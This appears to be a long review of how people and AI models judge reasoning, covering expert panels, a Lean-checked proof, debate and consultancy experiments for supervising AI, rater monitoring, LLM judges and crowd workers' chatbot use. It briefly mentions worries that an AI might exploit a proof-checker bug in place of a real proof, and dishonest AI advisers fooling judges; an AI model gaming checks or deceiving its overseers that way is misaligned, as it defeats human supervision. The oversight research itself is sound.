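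In *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions without seeing the source papers. At least five of the eight chose the official answer for 94.0% of the questions.

That high figure is for the panel as a whole. On 414 of the questions, two or three of the chemists were wrong, so individual chemists can't have been right more than about 80% of the time on average. But in 77.5% of those 414 cases, the chemists who were wrong had picked different wrong answers. If they had all chosen the same one, it might have been as good as the official answer. Voting works well here because the experts make different mistakes, unlike the crowd workers on misleading reasoning problems.

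### Judging whole pieces of research

A research paper has no answer key, and checking one can take days, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for judges who already knew the question. They took the central question from each of two teams' unpublished papers, gave it to an AI agent with six days and $3,000 of model access, and asked the original authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

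The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and said they were confident or certain. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and the authors objected that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. Someone who checked only that the code ran and the paper looked complete would have missed these problems.

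These graders had spent months on the same questions, so few people could be better informed. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two papers, so it is weak evidence of how often such experts are right.

Reviewers in ordinary peer review don't know who wrote a paper, but their decisions are far less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those that happened to be accepted.

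Experts have trouble agreeing on shorter research texts too. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas without knowing which system had produced each one. Their scores correlated at 0.57 on average across six qualities, and they agreed least on soundness, the quality closest to good reasoning. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing compared pairs of AI research reports. Two raters picked the same report less than 68% of the time, no better than crowd workers did on reasoning problems. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which gathered 25,139 expert ratings, experts did give weak ideas low scores, while AI judges found nearly everything acceptable.

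### What people check in a 17-million-line proof

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people and computers divided the work of checking the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is short and belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof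 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. That check matters because any statement can be proved if it is added as an axiom.

The checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes a series of bugs that people found in them that year, partly because AI had become good at finding bugs. Some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an AI do this unprompted, but he built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

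Most of the human judgment therefore goes into deciding whether the formal statement means what people think it means. This needs checking because a paper may come with Lean code that proves something else. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the post reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw that it compiled could easily have assumed that it did.

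Someone also has to understand the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument himself. The Lean communities also look forward to work that explains the new ideas in the Riemann proof. People may be well suited to judging such explanations, since mathematicians agreed closely when they compared proofs by how well they explained a result.

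A computer can check a proof only if the statement to be proved is precise. Nobody can yet write such a statement for the claim that a drug is worth its side effects or that a contract is unfair, so people still have to judge the reasoning behind such claims directly.

### Choosing and monitoring the raters

For difficult material, researchers have begun to choose raters by qualification. Hosking and colleagues required only that raters be native English speakers with a perfect approval record on earlier crowd work. Two years later, Dekoninck and colleagues approached their Olympiad judges individually and gave university-level problems only to those with the right background. Specialists cost more and are harder to replace, so it matters more whether each one works carefully.

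The obvious method is to have a senior expert re-label a sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works badly for preferences. In their model, a rater judges carefully on a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Careful people may still prefer different answers, so a disagreement with the expert proves nothing by itself. If p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does, then:

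chance of agreeing with the expert = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

For a close pair where p and q are both 0.6, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 51.6% of the time. That difference is too small to detect with any reasonable number of checks. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, though their labels would then need checking too.

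Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some of the same pairs twice, without involving an expert. If careful raters lapse into guessing on a small share δ of their second looks, then:

chance of repeating the first choice = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, the careful rater repeats the first choice 95% of the time, and the rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats it 86% of the time. This difference can be detected with far fewer checks. Close pairs cause no special problem in this model because each rater is compared only with themselves. Real raters may change their answers more often on close pairs, or they may remember their first choice.

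Repeated pairs, however, test whether raters are consistent, not whether they are right, so a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass. Liu and colleagues also study how to pay raters for consistency, and find that pay that rises steadily with the measured score works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold. If the score comes from repeated pairs, this scheme would also pay raters for consistently following a simple rule. Including some items with a known but well-hidden mistake would catch these raters, but an expert has to find the mistakes first.

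## Does debate or an AI adviser make non-expert judges accurate enough?

People who can't find the mistake in an argument may still recognise it once someone points it out. Debate, a proposed way of supervising AI, relies on this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who couldn't check either answer alone decides which is right. In most experiments, people became more accurate after reading a debate, but researchers have yet to show that they do better than someone who trusts a model that is usually right.

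In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), their argument works if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debaters who expect their opponents to expose false claims have a reason not to make them, so training AI systems to win debates should also train them to be honest. The argument fails if the truth is too complicated to explain, or if judges prefer a false answer that fits what they already believe.

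### Three ways to advise a judge

In this research, the rater is called a judge, and picks one of two answers instead of rating how well each is argued. Michael and colleagues ran their debates like this:

1. The judge reads a question and two possible answers, and estimates how likely each is to be right.
2. Two debaters, one for each answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
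3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn.
4. After each round, the judge updates the estimates and either continues or stops.

Other studies fix the number of rounds or leave out the judge's questions.

In consultancy, the judge hears from only one adviser, who must argue for a randomly chosen answer and is therefore right half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human approval.

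In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is right, much as a chatbot does. A judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right as often as the adviser is, which could be 75% or 95% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, the same judge would score 50%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider open consultancy the fairer comparison for debate because ordinary consultancy can force advisers to defend answers they would reject.

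### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The first experiments to show that debate helps human judges used questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, take turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In consultancies, a dishonest adviser fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the difference disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

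The judges also earned a score that depended on how sure they were:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% probability would score −1. Only the debates between people did better on average, at −0.89. Consultancy with human advisers averaged −1.24, even though judges were right three quarters of the time, because confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 5% scores −4.3.

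Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with only the question and the answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

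Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test whether the better argument tends to win. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because those arguing for the right answer gained more than those arguing for the wrong one. But when judges heard from only one adviser, more persuasive advisers made them less accurate, since nobody contradicted the advisers when they were wrong.

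### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers claims about COVID-19, a subject many people already have views on, whereas few have views on a story they haven't read. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies, citing reference sources.

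| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better, which is the main reason debate ended 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead for sceptics. The researchers base their claim that debate helped mainstream judges most on these gaps.

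*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, with responses from 507 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the true statement from a pair about a scientific or technological development that most people know little about. In a pair about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned them, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for early research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Each participant chose a statement, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

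Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

The rise with debate is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it should because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more wrong answers to correct. Suppose people had changed their minds at the same rates but the starting points were swapped. The debate group would have gone from 51% to about 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The consultancy group would have gone from 41% to about 47%, a gain of 6 points even though the adviser was no help.

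Comparing only the final results avoids this problem, but the 9-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. With samples this small, its 95% range runs from about −6 to +24. The better evidence for debate is that only 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy.

An accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is also hard to distinguish from chance. Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after people read the debate and before any discussion. The 59% is clearly better than chance, but far below the 88% in the story experiment.

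Debate didn't fully overcome mistaken beliefs either. Before the debate, 45 of the 92 people held a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to only 44% after the debate.

Carro and colleagues also grouped judges who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% expected from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Discussion between judges didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%, but it made them more confident. In consultancy, too, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy slipped.

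The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, and no subject expert checked them, so some answers counted as right may be doubtful.

### An adviser who is usually right

Assigning an adviser the wrong side half the time makes an experiment easy to analyse, but few people would consult such an adviser. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested open consultation instead, with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

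In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then questioned an older OpenAI model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which is close to a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The difference in improvement wasn't statistically significant overall, but people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones where human supervision could help. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the groups on these questions, so the result needs repeating.

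In the second study, 106 freelancers had much more time and better tools. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

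Ten more people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. AI advice plausibly lowers good researchers' scores, but this group is too small to show it.

### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues think the freelancers showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. After 20 minutes of research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. An explanation usually makes several claims, and some will be true even if the conclusion is false. Someone who confirms one of the true claims may trust the whole answer more. In the second part of the study, a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent this.

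Confirmation bias is one possible explanation, but these were hard questions, and the web pages people found may have been misleading in the same way as the model's answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how people's confidence changes on the same questions with and without seeing an answer first.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for debate as well as for single advisers. Debate works best when the judge doesn't know which side the model really favours, but people who evaluate a powerful model will often know or be able to guess its answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a model is telling the truth when it says it shares human values. The evaluator may already expect it to be truthful because it is so often right about other things.

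### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judges' accuracy unaided | With both sides argued | With one adviser | How often the adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 84% | 74% | half the time |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 78% | half the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 70% | 60% | half the time |
| Carro and colleagues | 41–51% | 58% | 49% | half the time |
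| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 73% | 69% | three quarters of the time |

Debate produced the highest accuracy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story, and the other side can't deny that it is in the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Judges in the supersonic flight debate had no verified quotations. One debater could say that supersonic airliners had flown and the other that they had never worked reliably, and judges had to decide whom to believe.

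The judges in the story experiments were also more practised than Carro and colleagues' participants, who each judged a single question. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people, kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well, and gave them weeks of practice.

Judges may also know some of the answers already, which can make an adviser look more useful than it is. In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model beat both the model alone and people without it. This could happen even if nobody caught a bad argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the rest. The person would score 85% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75) by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the others.

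Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. This evidence is weak, because hard questions may lead to longer conversations. But if the explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models become able to supply nearly everything their judges know.

The results also depend heavily on how often the adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues' published counts show that judges in consultancy were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right, and 37% when the adviser was wrong. The corresponding figures in Recchia and colleagues' first study are almost the same, at about 82% and 38%, although the questions and the models were different. If a is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, then:

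judge's accuracy = 0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

With an adviser that is right half the time, judges would be 60% accurate, which is what Rahman and colleagues found. With one that is right 75% of the time, they would be 72% accurate, close to the 71% in Recchia and colleagues' study. If the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time, judges would do better than they did with debate on the COVID-19 claims, but worse than the adviser alone. With an adviser that is right 96% of the time, they would be only 82% accurate. Real judges would probably learn to trust such an adviser more, which would raise their accuracy but also make them miss more of its mistakes.

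The same result can count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the adviser improved people's accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the adviser alone. The improvement over unaided judgment matters most to someone who just wants an answer, but someone who wants to supervise the model needs a judge who adds something the model doesn't already provide. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any method of this kind than with open consultation with a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' later study didn't include open consultation for its human judges, so it couldn't test this comparison.

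Experiments with AI judges suggest when adding a critic might help. In Elasky and colleagues' study, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Unlike in the story experiments, the judge had access to all the information it needed. Adding the critic improved judgments in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critique. In the two combinations where it did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique than when it did not. Further rounds of argument brought no improvement over a single critique.

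In the three successful combinations, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and people may not behave like AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that could be due to chance.

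### Assisted novices and unaided experts

The story experiments come closest to comparing assisted non-experts with unaided experts. Khan and colleagues' judges, who hadn't read the stories, answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate. In an earlier study, people who had read the stories and had no time limit answered 89% of similar questions correctly. Informed readers should score above 89% on Khan and colleagues' questions, because every untimed reader in the earlier study had answered those questions correctly. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling for their own questions at about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above their judges' accuracy with human debaters.

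The "experts" in this comparison had only read a story, so any novice could have become one in about an hour. A few quotations can make up for not having read a text, but they may help much less when a judge has never studied the subject, such as chemistry or law.

The studies of COVID-19 claims, unfamiliar science, and law and medicine didn't test a group of unaided experts on the same questions. Recchia and colleagues had experts prepare the questions and confirm the answers, but not take the test. A few of their freelancers had professional experience (16 in medicine and 10 in law), but it made no significant difference to their results. That is weak evidence against an expert advantage, because the analysis combined all four subjects, and a doctor would have faced as many questions on Lojban as on surgery.

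## Should AI models do the rating instead?

Recent AI models sort texts into categories about as reliably as doctoral students, and better than crowd workers. There is much less evidence that they can judge arguments, partly because experts often disagree about which argument is better.

### A model that agrees with itself

In 2024, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate the Dagstuhl arguments on the same 15 dimensions as the experts and students. They ran each prompt three times and treated the runs as three raters. Agreement among PaLM 2's runs reached an alpha of 0.99, compared with 0.40 among the experts.

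These figures measure different things. The experts had different backgrounds and standards, so when they agree, the cause is probably something in the argument. Three runs of one model differ only by a little randomness in word choice, so they are like three ratings of the same argument by one person. If that person misreads the argument, all three scores will be wrong in the same way.

Users can make a model's ratings more or less consistent between runs by changing a setting called temperature, which controls randomness. In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025) had three models rate 2,184 arguments from company earnings calls. For GPT-4o, kappa between runs was 0.83 to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.67 to 0.80 at 0.7, depending on which quality it was rating. Its agreement with the human labels hardly changed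 between the two temperatures.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown repeated runs to behave like separate raters. They report that adding five PaLM 2 runs to the three experts raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, but ten of the 28 pairs among those eight raters compare PaLM 2 with itself. Adding a single run, which creates no such pairs, lowered alpha to 0.37, so PaLM 2 probably agreed with the experts slightly less than they agreed with one another.

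### Models, doctoral students and crowd workers

Nakamura and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. They took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Three doctoral students and 13 models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, answered separately with the same instructions. The table leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse than the rest.

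| Tasks | Alpha among the students | Alpha between each model and the students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher student agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower student agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study, the ten on which the models had disagreed least and the ten on which they had disagreed most. The workers agreed with the students clearly less than the models did.

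Models and students also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched a given student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, but only 66% when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and vague instructions cause much of the disagreement.

This is good evidence for text classification, but deciding whether a speech is about taxes is much easier than deciding whether its reasoning is sound. The three students were also the paper's authors and had predicted that models would match people. GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, helped write the instructions, although the results were similar for three studies with their original instructions. The students had no practice rounds, and their alpha on one task, recognising emotive rhetoric, was −0.02. Nakamura and colleagues say they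 did not compare models with trained expert coders.

### A model can match one panel and not another

Narayanan analysed expert and crowd scores for 1,600 news summaries and found them almost unrelated, so a model couldn't match both. Narayanan also had six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 score the same summaries. The largest version's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's, so someone who had checked the model only against the crowd would have thought it useless.

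From the smallest version of the model to the largest, which is 64 times the size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. A single expert's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the other two, so the model didn't yet agree with the experts as well as another expert did. But the experts had seen one another's scores before their final round, which probably raised their agreement.

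*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar pattern with two model judges. They agreed with experts more than the crowd's median rating did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the models and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts, and the models' scores were much lower than the experts'. But probes, which are simple predictors that use a model's internal activity, reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60 with the experts on fluency. The models' internal activity evidently contained more information about fluency than their scores did, so a better way of extracting scores might help.

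### Tests on arguments and reasoning

For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of AI-written legal arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and each graduate chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (56%), far less often than crowd workers had agreed about reasoning problems. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.11.

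No rater could agree well with both graduates. On the 80 pairs that divided them, a model that matches one must contradict the other, so its highest possible average agreement with the two is:

(100 + 80/2) / 180 = 78%

The graduates and the model judges agreed that GPT-5.1 was the best writer overall. But the model judges seemed to respond to features the graduates didn't consider important. So a model may be useful for ranking systems over many arguments, even if its choice on a single pair means little.

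*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) also suggests that models are better at ranking than at scoring. Three model judges assessed AI reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases under three experimental settings. The models ranked the settings in the same order but gave them different scores. The study also found that reasoning quality had essentially no relation to whether the AI had predicted the court's decision, so the court's decisions couldn't be used to check the ratings.

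Experts agree more about medical facts. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to clinical questions, GPT-4o agreed with experts on correctness and relevance about as well as experts agreed with each other. The study still recommends using models only as a supplement when experts are scarce.

Such comparisons can favour the model, because an average of two experts' ratings is easier to match than either expert's alone. In a 2026 study of emotional support from chatbots, model judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts' ratings. The experts' kappa with each other was only 0.40 on one of the three qualities. *What Users Cannot See*, which reports the study, warns that a higher figure for the models doesn't mean they outperformed the experts. The same caution applies to the clinical result, which also used average expert ratings.

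### Teaching a model the experts' standards

Even a capable model may not know what experts in a field care about. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed experts about how they assess the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. They turned the interviews into written standards, had other experts label sources by those standards, and adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels. On new sources, agreement between two experts (alpha) was 0.83 for the type of source, such as scholarly or commercial, and 0.69 for whether a state controlled it.

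The researchers then gave two AI coding agents a short description of the task and some examples, but no expert labels. Each agent wrote its own scoring guide and revised it once.

| Agreement with the experts | Expert-guided judge | Codex, unguided | Claude Code, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking individual sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
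| Rating the sources of a whole answer (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The guided judge also used Claude Code, so the guidance made a large difference. But nobody had told the unguided agents how the experts defined a bad source, so part of the gap reflects missing instructions rather than poor judgment. A fairer test would give an ordinary model the finished standards, without the labelled examples or the rounds of adjustment. The lead researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such judges. Even the guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts on whole answers.

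Written standards helped much less in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026). Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to make a model reproduce the scores that nine individual experts gave to business proposals. With the best method for each expert, the model gave exactly the right score 23% to 46% of the time, depending on the expert. Adding each expert's own account of their criteria to a description of their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and helped for only one.

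People may not be able to explain all of their judgment, and these experts described their criteria only after scoring. Some of the qualities were also vague. In one set of experiments, the model matched an average of 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. A source's type is easier to judge because it is usually clear from who published it.

The experts' own scores were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small. Lin and colleagues tested only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger one might have done much better, but the experts' inconsistency would still limit how reliably any model could predict their scores.

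### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Hiring crowd workers no longer guarantees human ratings. The best measurement of how often workers use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 completed studies. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. About 5% of the workers (21 people) accounted for 64% of those submissions.

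About half the cases involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen. Workers also had little reason to stop, since they were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower than 1%. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which would raise the estimate, but many also used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see.

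Chatbot use among crowd workers depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected people of using a chatbot if they admitted it or copied and pasted in a way that suggested it. This applied to 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and the method can't prove that a chatbot wrote anything, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

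Only 67% of the suspected users passed a multiple-choice reading check that chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people let a chatbot write their text answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. A rater might therefore submit a well-written explanation with a rating they hadn't thought about.

Researchers have trouble detecting when crowd workers use chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had seen chatbot text in them. Nearly two thirds of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots typically took longer than others, although the difference could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected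 use fell to about 28%, but 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Workers' use of chatbots also undermines averaging. If ten workers ask the same chatbot, they give roughly the same opinion ten times, and their high agreement would look like reliability. A model could also seem to match human judgment when it is matching another model's. The crowd workers in the forced-choice study made their choices before ChatGPT existed, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

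### A rater that makes the writer's mistakes

A model that rates another model's reasoning may have learned from similar text and have similar weaknesses. If one model makes the slip that leads to 25% in the flying-licence problem, a second model that makes the same slip will approve the answer.

A rater can be very accurate overall and still miss many such mistakes. For example, a writer might get 10% of problems wrong, and a rater might check its work by solving each problem itself and comparing the answers. If the rater repeats the writer's mistake on half of those problems and gets every other problem right, it is 95% accurate but approves half of the writer's wrong answers. If the rater's errors were independent of the writer's, it would approve at most 5% of them.

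*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that related models make similar judgements. When models labelled what tutors say to pupils, the labels varied much more between companies than between models from the same company. Asking a model to imitate a particular expert, with the expert's own writings as a guide, produced little variation. It therefore seems sensible to use a rater from a different company than the model being rated. But no model in the study judged another's reasoning, so the results don't show how many errors this precaution would catch.

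### Sending experts the cases that divide models

If models from different companies disagree about an item, it is probably difficult or the instructions are unclear. He and colleagues used this to decide which items two education experts should look at. Six models from six companies labelled 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors, choosing from 29 kinds of teaching move or none. The researchers measured disagreement with a formula based on entropy:

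D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum covers every label that at least one model chose, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. It is 0.25 if five models agree and one differs, and 0.39 if the models split evenly between two labels.

Each expert then labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained each choice, without seeing the models' labels. A model used the experts' labels and explanations to rewrite the project's codebook, the written instructions for labelling. The researchers also tried two other ways of using the experts' time. They tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks.

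| Source of the codebook | Time per expert | Models' accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' first draft | not reported | 53.4% |
| A model's revision, with no expert help | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revision | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

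The three-hour figure is misleading on its own, because these experts had already spent six months on the project. Their 300 hours also produced the labels that the researchers used for testing. A newcomer couldn't expect the same result in three hours. The experts' codebook may have done worse because they wrote it for people, not models.

The study doesn't show how much the choice of disputed remarks contributed, because it didn't test having the experts label and explain remarks picked at random. Random remarks might have worked nearly as well. The study gives better evidence that disagreement marks difficult items. On 825 remarks that the experts had labelled earlier, the models' majority vote was less accurate where the models disagreed more.

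Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for political texts, and add a way to report what remains unclear. Suppose 300 of 1,000 texts clearly express a certain view, 600 clearly don't, and 100 could be labeled either way. Nakamura and colleagues would report that between 30% and 40% of the texts express the view, because forcing a label on the last 100 would give a single but arbitrary total.

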